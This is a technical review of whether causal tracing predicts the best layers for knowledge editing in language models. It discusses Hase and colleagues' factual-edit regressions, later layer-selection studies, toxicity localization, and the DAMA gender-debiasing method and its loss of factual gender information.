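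Even in GPT-J, the tracing of gender bias may have had little influence on which exact layers were edited. Meng and colleagues had already chosen layers 3 to 8 for MEMIT by tracing 501 facts, and Cai and colleagues apparently reused them for all five models. Other researchers have edited slightly different ranges in Llama models. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* edited layers 5 to 10, and Li and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3. A fixed rule, such as editing six layers near the bottom at the occupation word, would have led to the same edit without any tracing of stereotypes.

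The three positions are too far apart to distinguish that rule from the tracing. Comparing edits of layers 3 to 8 with edits of layers 0 to 5 or 8 to 13 would have shown how closely the best site follows the traced one. The comparison also uses only averages, so it doesn't show whether the early edit worked best on the sentences where tracing had found the strongest early effects. Hase and colleagues made that kind of check for facts.

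## Testing whether causal tracing predicts edit success: Hase and colleagues on factual edits

Cai and colleagues compared tracing with editing by averaging over many sentences, as Meng and colleagues had done for facts. The two averages can peak at the same layers even if tracing doesn't predict how well any individual edit works. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work better at a layer where tracing finds more of that fact. Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the tracing results and edit success.

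### One tracing result and one edit for each fact and layer

The main experiment used GPT-J and CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test factual edits. Each entry contains a prompt, its true answer, and a false answer for the edit to install. One edit, for example, changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. Entries also include rewordings of the prompt, which should give the new answer after the edit, and prompts about similar subjects, which should not. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of the dataset and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

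They traced each fact by adding noise to the subject's name and restoring feed-forward outputs in windows of five layers. At each layer they took the largest effect at any token and divided it by the probability that the noise had removed:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For a prompt about the Space Needle, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise lowers it to 0.001. If restoring a window raised it to 0.46, the tracing effect would be about 0.5.

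They then edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, where 28 is the last layer, and measured the rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.90 has a rewrite score of 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The exact location of the peak depends partly on the window, because windows near either end of the network are cut short. With a window of ten, the result for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Restoring more layers gives layer 5 an advantage over the layers below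 it. Cai and colleagues also used windows of ten, so the same distortion could affect their early peak.

### Separating the layer from the tracing effect

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

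Hase and colleagues also fitted three regressions to the pooled results from all layers. The first predicted the rewrite score from the edited layer alone, the second from the tracing effect alone, and the third from both. A regression's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rewrite scores that it accounts for.

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

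The comparison between the first and last rows matters most because it shows how much the tracing effect adds once the layer is known. An invented example with four facts and two layers shows why this comparison differs from comparing averages.

| Fact | Tracing effect, early | Tracing effect, late | Rewrite score, early | Rewrite score, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
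| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Early edits work better for facts C and D, even though their traces are stronger at the late layer. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might miss this and conclude that tracing had found the right place to edit, because the average trace and the average rewrite score are both higher at the early layer. Choosing the layer with the stronger trace for each fact would give an average rewrite score of 0.70, whereas always editing the early layer would give 0.90.

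In this example, predicting edit success from the layer alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.94, and predicting it from tracing alone gives 0.27. Tracing has some predictive value on its own only because traces tend to be stronger at the early layer, where edits also work better. Among edits at the same layer, a stronger trace doesn't predict a better edit, so adding tracing to the layer leaves the $R^2$ at 0.94. In the real data, tracing had an even lower $R^2$ of 0.016 on its own, and adding it to the layer raised the $R^2$ by only 0.001.

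### Injecting, reversing, erasing, amplifying and forcing facts

Tracing measures the recovery of a true answer from a noisy input, while the ROME edits installed a false answer on a clean input. Perhaps tracing would predict a kind of edit that resembles it more closely. Hase and colleagues tried five:

- Error injection, the original task, makes the false answer likely.
- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
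- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the true answer.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy.

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and the same goal as tracing.

They made each kind of edit with four methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers with a limit on how far any weight could move. The five-layer edits could cover exactly the window of layers restored in tracing. The table gives the $R^2$ for the layer alone, then for the layer and tracing together.

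| Edit | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.677 → 0.678 | 0.756 → 0.758 | 0.775 → 0.777 |
| Tracing reversal | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.212 → 0.218 | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.751 → 0.752 |
| Fact erasure | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.925 → 0.925 | 0.643 → 0.646 | 0.698 → 0.700 |
| Fact amplification | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.905 → 0.906 | 0.383 → 0.393 | 0.424 → 0.436 |
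| Fact forcing | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.345 → 0.354 | 0.697 → 0.724 | 0.634 → 0.666 |

Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, on the fact-forcing task with five-layer fine-tuning. The relationship there was positive and statistically significant, so tracing has some predictive value when the edit is nearly the same operation as the tracing. Even so, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using tracing to choose the layer.

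The result for fact erasure is the most relevant to stereotypes, because a debiasing edit also weakens an existing preference. Tracing added no more than 0.3 points there with any method, although knowing where a fact is strongest could plausibly help to remove it.

### How an edit can override other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. A model builds up its answer gradually, so the edited layer may come before or after the layers where tracing locates the fact. ROME worked at so many of GPT-J's layers that an edit at one layer could apparently outweigh the contributions of five or ten others.

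This is plausible because ROME chooses its new value by running the rest of the network and adjusting the value until the final prediction changes. If later layers still push towards "Spain", the search can find a value that pushes harder towards "Sweden" or changes what those layers do, so the edit can work without removing the old information from its source.

Hase and colleagues left this hypothesis for others to test. Another possible explanation for their results is that tracing is too unstable on individual facts to predict anything about them. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but at layer 12 or layer 20 with two other wordings. If the traced layer moves that much when only the wording changes, a weak correlation with edit success is unsurprising.

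The two explanations have different implications for how models store facts, but whether the trace is unstable or irrelevant, it doesn't help researchers choose a layer to edit.

### How much was left to predict

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation in success for any measure to predict. The high scores were partly deliberate, because Hase and colleagues tuned each method on layer 6 to score as high as 99% without doing too much damage elsewhere.

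The $R^2$ of 0.947 for the layer is therefore less impressive than it looks. Hase and colleagues report that predictions from the layer alone had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.073. Together with the $R^2$, this implies that the rewrite scores had a standard deviation of $0.073/\sqrt{1-0.947}$, or about 0.32. Eight of the nine layers averaged above 0.96, so the scores could vary that much only if the average at layer 28 was close to zero.

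An edit at layer 28 has to fail for most prompts, because no attention layer remains to carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. Almost all of the predictive power of the choice of layer therefore comes from this one layer, and the regression does not show that choosing between, say, layers 5 and 13 matters much for the rewrite score. The choice of layer also leaves only 5.3% of the variation unexplained, and tracing explains about a fiftieth of that.

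The other results address most of this objection. In seven of the twenty combinations in the table above, the layer alone accounts for less than half of the variation, yet tracing still adds little. For ROME's error-injection edits, the layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation in how well the new answer carried over to reworded prompts, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For the effect on similar subjects, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%.

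Even these gains may not help someone editing a model, because the combined regression fits a separate slope for each layer, and a negative slope raises the $R^2$ as much as a positive one. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite score with the scores for rewordings and similar subjects, the average had a somewhat negative relationship with tracing at most layers.

They made several other checks, none of which changed the conclusion:

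- They selected the 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, where a mismatch between tracing and editing should matter most. Tracing added 0.2 points for ROME.
- They measured the tracing effect only at the subject's last token, where ROME edits. The correlation was not positive at any layer.
- They set feed-forward outputs to zero instead of restoring them after noise, and again found correlations near zero.
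- They repeated the experiment with ZSRE, a dataset of factual questions, and with GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about 2 points.

The regressions contain no term for the fact itself, and some facts may be hard to edit at every layer. This variation between facts could hide a tendency for each fact to be easiest to edit at the layer where its trace is strongest. To test for that, researchers need to compare edit success across layers for the same fact.

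### One fixed layer against the best layer for each fact

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much editing could improve if the layer were chosen separately for each fact. They used a revised version of ROME to edit each fact at each layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average.

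On CounterFact, editing the fixed layer lost at most 1.3 percentage points of rewrite accuracy compared with picking the best of many attempts for each fact. Across five datasets and three models, six of the fifteen comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. The largest losses were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% rather than 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% rather than 93.0% in Gemma. These differences probably overstate what a perfect way of choosing the layer could gain, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky.

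This helps explain the negative result, because if editing one layer for every fact works almost as well as editing each fact's best layer, tracing each fact can improve edits only a little, even when the tracing is accurate. Datta and colleagues found that the layers where edits worked well differed between models but hardly between datasets, so an editor could find one by trying edits on a small sample.

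Averaged tracing may still find a reasonable layer for a model. They report that layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones, though usually worse than those chosen by a gradient-based measure. On GPT-2 XL, the gradient measure's average advantage in an overall score was only 1.94%, but its advantage was much larger in some cases. On WikiBio, the traced layer in Gemma had a rewrite accuracy of 68.2%, about 17 points below the best fixed layer.

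Developers of editing methods still use averaged tracing. *Moir* (2026) traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six model configurations and chose the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect peaked at layer 4.

Some evidence favours choosing layers by tracing rather than by a fixed rule. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers in Gemma 3, using a separate trained network to produce the edits. The traced layers were slightly better on three of five measures and raised one of the two generalization scores from 70.90 to 75.01. They scored lower on the fifth measure, which tests whether unrelated answers stay the same, with 17.43 against 19.83 for the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the first generalization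 score further, to 76.25, but lowered the other from 93.33 to 91.09.

However, "always edit the last three layers" is a weak baseline. The comparison did not include a fixed range of early or middle layers, which most feed-forward editing methods use.

### The token position and the limits of the result

Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with helping to identify the subject's last token as the place to edit. The evidence for this comes from averages, and they note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence.

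Results from newer models support editing at the last subject token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in several passes instead of writing from left to right. In these models, the vector at the subject can draw on words that come after it, so the last subject token is no longer the first place where the whole name is available. MEMIT edits still worked best at that token, which tracing had also pointed to, in both diffusion models in the main comparison, LLaDA and Dream. Edits remained strong at the first subject token but were much weaker after the subject.

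Tracing was less consistent at predicting which layers to edit. Park and Jo moved a window of four edited layers through each model and compared the average edit success with the average tracing effect. The two rankings of layers had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in Dream, so a fault in tracing does not explain the low correlation. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trial and error, settling on layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5.

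Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only short English prompts about facts, in two models with at most 6 billion parameters. They caution that results may differ for other kinds of knowledge, larger models and other editing methods. The later work extends the comparison to newer models, but it still covers only facts and relies mostly on averages.

### What the same test would require for stereotypes

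In the layer comparison by Cai and colleagues, early edits worked better than later ones. This could be because tracing shows where to edit, or because early layers are the best place to edit whatever the trace shows. These explanations predict different results only for occupations whose traces are strongest outside the early layers. If the strongest trace for "librarian" were at layer 14, editing should work best there under the first explanation and at layers 3 to 8 under the second.

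Research on locating gender bias often ranks components by their overall effect, which can't separate these predictions. For example, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) describes selecting the components that most change a model's behaviour across a task. A ranking like this gives one set of components for the whole model.

Early layers may also change for reasons unrelated to bias. *What Changed?* (2022) used causal mediation to compare language models before and after debiasing and found the largest differences in the first two layers, including the embeddings. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed these layers most, so a large change in them does not show that the bias was in those layers.

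A fact-by-fact test could be adapted to stereotypes by tracing each occupation, editing it separately at several layers, and checking whether the pronoun gap shrinks most where the trace is strongest. The test would have to compare the fraction of the gap recovered in tracing with the fraction removed by editing. A larger gap leaves more to recover and more to remove, so the raw amounts could be correlated across occupations even if the location of the edit did not matter.

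The test might also come out differently for stereotypes than for facts. ROME only has to make a new answer likely, so too strong an edit does little harm to its rewrite score. A debiasing edit has to make "he" and "she" equally likely, and too strong an edit reverses the stereotype. Perhaps the correction is easier to control across different sentences when the edited layer is close to the source of the bias. Cai and colleagues' edits to middle layers did much worse than their edits to early layers, whereas ROME's rewrite score hardly varied over most of GPT-J's layers. The choice of layer may therefore matter more for stereotypes than for facts, though this does not mean that tracing is the best way to choose it.

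### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers sometimes reason in the other direction, concluding that the tracing was right because an edit at the traced place changed the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

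They first repeated an existing method that trains a probe on each head. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, in this case whether an answer is truthful. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to their outputs, calculated from the difference between truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing any of 16 random draws of 16 heads each ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right location to edit.

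However, the selection and the edit used the same activations, so a head that separates true from false answers poorly will also supply a poor vector for the edit. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training a small change on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the selected heads then worked about as well as training the corresponding weights in the whole model, but editing random heads often worked just as well.

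They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were about as effective as training the full set, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, so they may be special in some way that does not affect what the model writes.

This experiment concerns attention heads found with probes, so it does not directly test causal tracing or feed-forward edits. But it does show that comparisons between locations depend on the quality of the edit. A method developed for the traced layers may do badly at other layers, even if a different edit would work there. To compare layers fairly, researchers need to optimize the edit separately at each one.

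### Locating a mechanism instead of an output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization can help editing if it identifies the right components. They looked for the feed-forward layers that add a fact to the subject's running vector, before later components turn it into an answer, whereas causal tracing measures a component's effect on the final answer.

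They worked with Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. One dataset contains 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find where a model looks up an athlete's sport, they trained probes to predict the sport from the running vectors after different layers, and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give some athletes a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model and, separately, components with the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random.

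The methods differed most on multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, which had a different format from training prompts such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". When the edits assigned new sports to individual athletes, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at any other location. Editing causally traced components did no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes did worse, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

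They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the original answers after edits at traced components, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. After the traced edits, probes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers, so these edits had apparently left the fact in place and changed how the model used it.

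When the edit reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, however, most locations gave similar results. Guo and colleagues also selected layers for a whole set of facts, so they did not test whether the best layer varies from fact to fact. Their result supports choosing layers by their function, but an editor could then use the same layers for every fact in the set.

A multiple-choice test like theirs could be useful for checking debiasing edits. An edit at the layers that most affect the pronoun could make a model give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "The nurse is crying because", yet the model might still choose "she" when asked who the nurse probably is.

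### Toxic text in GPT-2 XL

Stereotypes resemble offensive language more than facts in that there is often no single correct answer to replace them with. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) traced toxic text in GPT-2 XL and compared edits at the traced layers with edits elsewhere.

They selected 1,298 prompts that looked harmless but often led the model to write toxic text. These prompts don't have a subject the way factual prompts do, so they split the prompts into phrases and added noise to the phrase in each that a toxicity classifier scored highest. The first six feed-forward layers had the highest average effect.

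They then used MEMIT to make the model begin with a polite refusal. The table shows the share of toxic continuations and the perplexity on the prompts. A smaller rise in perplexity means less damage to the model.

| Edited layers | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.19 |
| One traced layer | 56.24% | 88.63 |
| One random layer, average of five runs | 47.53% | 88.13 |
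| Several traced layers | 53.42% | 105.63 |
| Several random layers | 28.61% | 106.06 |
| Several random layers among the first fifteen | 37.37% | 133.00 |

The abstract presents the fall in toxicity from 62.86% to 28.61% as the effect of editing, but that result came from editing randomly chosen layers. For several layers chosen by causal tracing, editing reduced toxicity by less than ten points at almost the same perplexity, so random choice was clearly better on these two measures.

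Perplexity does not capture all the damage, though. Das and colleagues saw degenerate text after random edits, and a language model grader rated continuations from traced edits as more coherent. A model that writes nonsense may score as less toxic without having become better. Only the single-layer random results are marked as averages, so the 28.61% may come from one unusually good or bad choice of layers.

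Tracing looked more useful when they lowered the probability of the toxic word without specifying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, editing traced layers this way left 22.25% of continuations toxic, compared with 19.41% for layers chosen at random from the first fifteen. But it damaged the model less, with a perplexity of 102.38 instead of 125.94 and slightly higher coherence (3.82 against 3.69). Hase and colleagues had found that tracing did not help with erasing facts, although they measured success for each fact and not the balance between removal and damage.

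Toxicity may also be less concentrated than these traces suggest. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) examined five newer small models, including versions of Gemma and Llama 3.2, and found toxicity dispersed across their components. The strongest edits, which changed ten layers at once, raised perplexity into the thousands in some models and made the text incoherent, a failure that a test counting only toxic continuations would miss.

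Researchers could test any tracing method more directly on a model in which they already know where the information is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) does this for unlearning, the removal of information from a trained model. It assigns certain data to specific weights before training on that data, so researchers can compare the location a method picks with the true one. They could train a similar model to associate occupations with pronouns in known layers, then test whether tracing locates the stereotype and whether those layers are the best ones to edit.

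## Editing later layers at the end of the prompt: DAMA and its successor 2DAMA

The Least Square Debias Method (LSDM) edits early layers with keys from the occupation word. Limisiewicz and colleagues traced gender bias in the LLaMA models and also found a strong effect in early layers at that word, but they edited a second site, in later layers at the last prompt token. Their method, DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), removes directions from a feed-forward layer's output instead of storing a new value for each occupation. It nearly eliminated the measured stereotype in LLaMA 7B but also removed most of the model's response to words that are male or female by definition.

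### Separating stereotypes from definitions

A strong preference for "she" is correct after "The nun laughed because" but stereotypical after "The nurse laughed because". The pronoun gap does not distinguish these cases. To measure them separately, Limisiewicz and colleagues used a list of professions that annotators had scored on two scales from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The factual score $x_f$ records gender by definition, and the stereotypical score $x_s$ records gender by association. On their poster for the same work, "nun" has a factual score of −0.8 and "waiter" 1.0, while "nurse" has a stereotypical score of −0.9 and "mechanic" 0.6.

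For each prompt they computed $y = P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})$ and fitted a regression over all prompts:

$$y = a_s\,x_s + a_f\,x_f + b$$

The stereotypical coefficient $a_s$ measures how much $y$ rises when the stereotypical score rises by one and the factual score stays the same. The factual coefficient $a_f$ measures the same effect for the factual score, which captures gender by definition, and $b$ is the preference for "he" that remains when both scores are zero. In the unedited LLaMA 7B, $a_s$ was 0.235, $a_f$ was 0.320 and $b$ was 0.072. For a word with a stereotypical score of 0.6 and no factual gender, such as "lifeguard", the regression predicts that "he" is $0.6 \times 0.235 + 0.072$, or about 21 percentage points, more probable than "she". In all four models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, $a_f$ was larger than $a_s$ and $b$ was positive.

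Unlike the pronoun gap, the coefficients are signed, so an edit that reversed the stereotype would make $a_s$ negative. But the regression accounts for only about half of the variation in $y$ ($R^2 = 0.494$ for the 7B model). The coefficients also shrink when a model uses fewer pronouns. If an edit halved the probabilities of both "he" and "she" after every prompt, $a_s$, $a_f$ and $b$ would all halve, even though the ratio between the pronouns stayed the same.

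### Two traced sites

For the tracing, they added noise of the usual strength to the occupation word's embeddings. Less noise left some of the stereotype in place, and they worried that more would also remove the information that the subject is a person. They then restored the feed-forward output at one layer and one token at a time, instead of using ten-layer windows as Cai and colleagues did, and refitted the regression to the restored runs. A high $a_s$ at a given layer and token means that restoring that output brings back much of the model's dependence on the stereotype.

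In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, layers 0 to 5 stood out at the occupation word and layers 18 to 25 at the last prompt token. The final layers had weakly negative coefficients, so their outputs apparently counteract the bias. The larger models had the same pattern at corresponding depths.

Causal tracing narrowed the choice to an early site and a later one. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the later site partly because it seemed to carry less information about factual gender when they traced the two coefficients separately. They also expected an edit there to generalize better to occupations outside the training set. This is plausible, since by the end of the prompt the model may have turned many different occupations into a common preference for one pronoun, but they did not test it against the early site.

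Tracing did not determine the exact layers either. The researchers edited layers 21 to 29, only five of which fall within the traced range of 18 to 25. In an appendix, they describe the later site more broadly, as between the 65th and 93rd percentiles of a model's layers, which matches the edited layers. They also ran a limited search over the number of layers and other settings.

A regression coefficient describes a whole set of prompts, so an occupation-by-occupation test would need a separate measure for each word.

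### From pronoun values to a projection

DAMA edits one layer at a time, starting with the lowest:

1. It runs prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" through the model and collects the vector that enters the down-projection at the last prompt token. These are the keys.
2. For each prompt it searches for three values, which make "he", "she" and "they" likely when they replace the layer's output.
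3. It multiplies the keys by the down-projection $W$ to get the layer's present outputs. Partial least squares, a statistical method that finds directions in which two sets of vectors vary together, then relates these outputs to the gendered values.
4. It takes the leading directions, 256 of them in LLaMA 7B, as the columns of a matrix $B$ and removes them from the layer's output.

The search in the second step minimizes

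$$-\log P(o \mid X) + \lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2\,\|z\|^2$$

where $z$ is the candidate value and $o$ the wanted pronoun. The middle term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on general prompts, and the last keeps the value small. The removal in the fourth step is a projection:

$$\hat W = P\,W, \qquad P = I - B\,(B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}$$

Because $\hat W$ has the same shape as $W$, the edited model is no larger or slower than the original.

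The third step can't work exactly as described. Before fitting, they subtract the average of each prompt's three values, so the values sum to zero, and then pair all three with the same output. The best linear prediction of three values from the same input is their average, which is now zero for every prompt, so the fit would find no relationship. DAMA had large effects in practice, so the code presumably differs from this description in some detail.

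For any key $k$, DAMA's projection subtracts the part of $Wk$ that lies along the removed directions. It does this at every token of every text, whereas the effect of a ROME or LSDM edit depends on how closely the input resembles an edited key.

Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that, assuming training had already found the least-squares solution, the projected matrix has the smallest squared error of any matrix whose outputs for the collected keys are perpendicular to the removed directions. They conclude that the edit breaks the link between stereotyped keys and gendered values without affecting other associations, but this can be true only of associations that don't use the removed directions.

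### Results on LLaMA

The table compares DAMA in LLaMA 7B with two alternatives that edit the same nine layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The WinoBias gap is accuracy on sentences whose correct answer fits the stereotype minus accuracy on those whose correct answer goes against it.

| Measure | Unedited | DAMA | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
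| Stereotypical coefficient | 0.235 | −0.005 | 0.209 | 0.144 |
| Factual coefficient | 0.320 | 0.038 | 0.282 | 0.261 |
| WinoBias gap (points) | 40.3 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 34.4 |
| StereoSet stereotype score, gender | 71.9 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 26.1 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Easy accuracy (%) | 69.1 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 |

DAMA removed the stereotypical coefficient for occupations it had not trained on, though the test used the same sentence templates as training. The effect was much smaller on other kinds of text. The WinoBias gap fell by about a fifth, and the StereoSet stereotype score moved only 12% of the way to the target of 50. LoRA did better on StereoSet but nearly doubled the perplexity. With LoRA, the model preferred a sensible completion to a meaningless one on 89.0% of StereoSet items, down from 95.5%, whereas DAMA left this share unchanged.

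On the larger models, DAMA reduced the stereotypical coefficient less:

| Model | Stereotypical coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap | Stereotype score | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 71.4 → 68.6 | 19.8 → 21.0 | 70.6 → 70.3 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 68.4 → 65.7 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 72.9 → 71.6 |
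| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 69.5 → 67.1 | 19.5 → 20.1 | 73.9 → 67.7 |

After editing, the 65B model lost 6.2 points on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions, 4.0 points on the harder ARC questions, and 2.4 points on OpenBookQA, another science test. Limisiewicz and colleagues nevertheless write that performance on other tasks did not deteriorate in the larger models. The 65B model had the most extensive edit, which removed a quarter of the dimensions (2,048 of 8,192) in each of 20 layers, compared with 6% in each of 9 layers in the 7B model. Its perplexity rose by only 0.6, so perplexity was a poor indicator of these losses.

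A smaller WinoBias gap isn't always an improvement, because accuracy can fall on both the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped halves of the test. In the 30B model, overall accuracy fell from 71.0% to 63.7%. Assuming the two halves are the same size, accuracy fell from about 89% to 77% on the stereotyped half and from 53% to 50% on the anti-stereotyped half. The same calculation gives a fall in both halves for the 13B model. In the 7B and 65B models, accuracy on the anti-stereotyped half rose by two to three points.

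The MEMIT baseline hardly changed anything. Limisiewicz and colleagues think this is because MEMIT alters specific key-value pairs, so the edit doesn't carry over to new occupations. But Cai and colleagues used essentially the same update at the early site and reduced the pronoun gap for ten unedited occupations by about a third.

The choice of target may better explain MEMIT's weak result. The baseline used a randomly drawn pronoun as the target for each prompt instead of equal probabilities. Prompts with the same template probably have similar keys at the last token, so MEMIT would have had to average conflicting targets. Limisiewicz and colleagues did not try MEMIT in the early layers, so we can't tell whether the method or the location caused the weak result.

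### What the layer experiments compared

To see how many layers to edit, the researchers started at a fixed late layer and added the layers above it one by one. In LLaMA 7B they started at layer 22, apparently counting from one, since they elsewhere give the range as 21 to 29. They also varied the number of removed directions from 32 to 1,024. Editing more layers or removing more directions reduced the bias further but raised the perplexity.

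This experiment cannot separate the effect of an edit's location from the effect of its size, because every edit that reached a higher layer also changed more layers. It also included no edits at the early site or in the middle of the network, so it does not show how well editing layers 0 to 5 would have worked in comparison. A comparison of layers would apply the same projection to nine layers at a time in several parts of the network, using keys from the token that tracing identified for each part.

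One result does support the tracing. Extending the edit to the last two layers, where tracing had found negative coefficients, made both the bias and the perplexity worse. If these layers' outputs counter the bias, removing gendered directions from them should increase it. A simple rule such as "edit the top third of the network" would have included these layers, so tracing was more useful here than the rule would have been. Removing directions just before the output may also be harmful because few later computations remain to compensate, but that would explain the higher perplexity more easily than the increase in bias.

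DAMA also succeeded in some of the late layers where Cai and colleagues' edits of Llama-7B had mostly failed. This may be because DAMA took its keys from the last prompt token instead of the occupation word, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

### The loss of factual gender

In LLaMA 7B the factual coefficient fell by 88%, from 0.320 to 0.038, which undermines the first reason for choosing the later site. The table shows the size of the change in the regression's predictions for three words, on the assumption that "nurse" and "mechanic" have no factual gender.

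| Word | Predicted $y$, unedited | Predicted $y$, after DAMA |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" ($x_s = -0.9$) | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| "mechanic" ($x_s = 0.6$) | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| A word that is male only by definition ($x_f = 1$) | 0.39 | 0.03 |

In an example from the paper, the unedited model gave "he" a 54% probability of following "The boy stayed up because". After the edit, it gave "he" 9%, less than it gave "of" or "the".

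Limisiewicz and colleagues had tried to prevent this by leaving words with factual gender out of the training set. That would help with a method whose effect depends on the key, but DAMA's projection acts on every output. If the model represents "male by definition" partly along the same directions as "male by stereotype", the projection removes both.

Suppose outputs have only two coordinates, the stereotype direction is $(1, 0)$, and the factual direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose also that "king" produces the output $(0.8, 0.6)$ and that later layers measure factual gender by taking the output's dot product with the factual direction. Before the edit, the dot product is 1. Removing the stereotype direction changes the output to $(0, 0.6)$ and lowers the dot product to 0.36. The edit therefore removes almost two-thirds of the factual signal, even though no factual words were used to make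 it.

Part of the fall in both coefficients comes from the model using fewer pronouns. After "The nurse laughed because", "she" fell from 39% to 5% while "he" rose only from 4% to 5%. The edit balanced the two but cut their combined probability from 43% to 10%. After "The lifeguard laughed because", the combined probability fell from 37% to 19%. These are only examples, and the paper does not give the average combined probability, which Cai and colleagues did report.

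ARC, OpenBookQA and MMLU (a broad exam of school and professional subjects) would not reveal this loss, and neither would the capability tests used for LSDM. Tests of commonsense knowledge about social groups, such as those used with the later method Fairness Stamp, come closer to detecting it.

In the paper, Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the mid-upper layers because those layers seemed to carry less factual gender information, but on the poster they report that the model stores stereotypical and factual gender in the same layers. The measured loss fits the poster's finding better.

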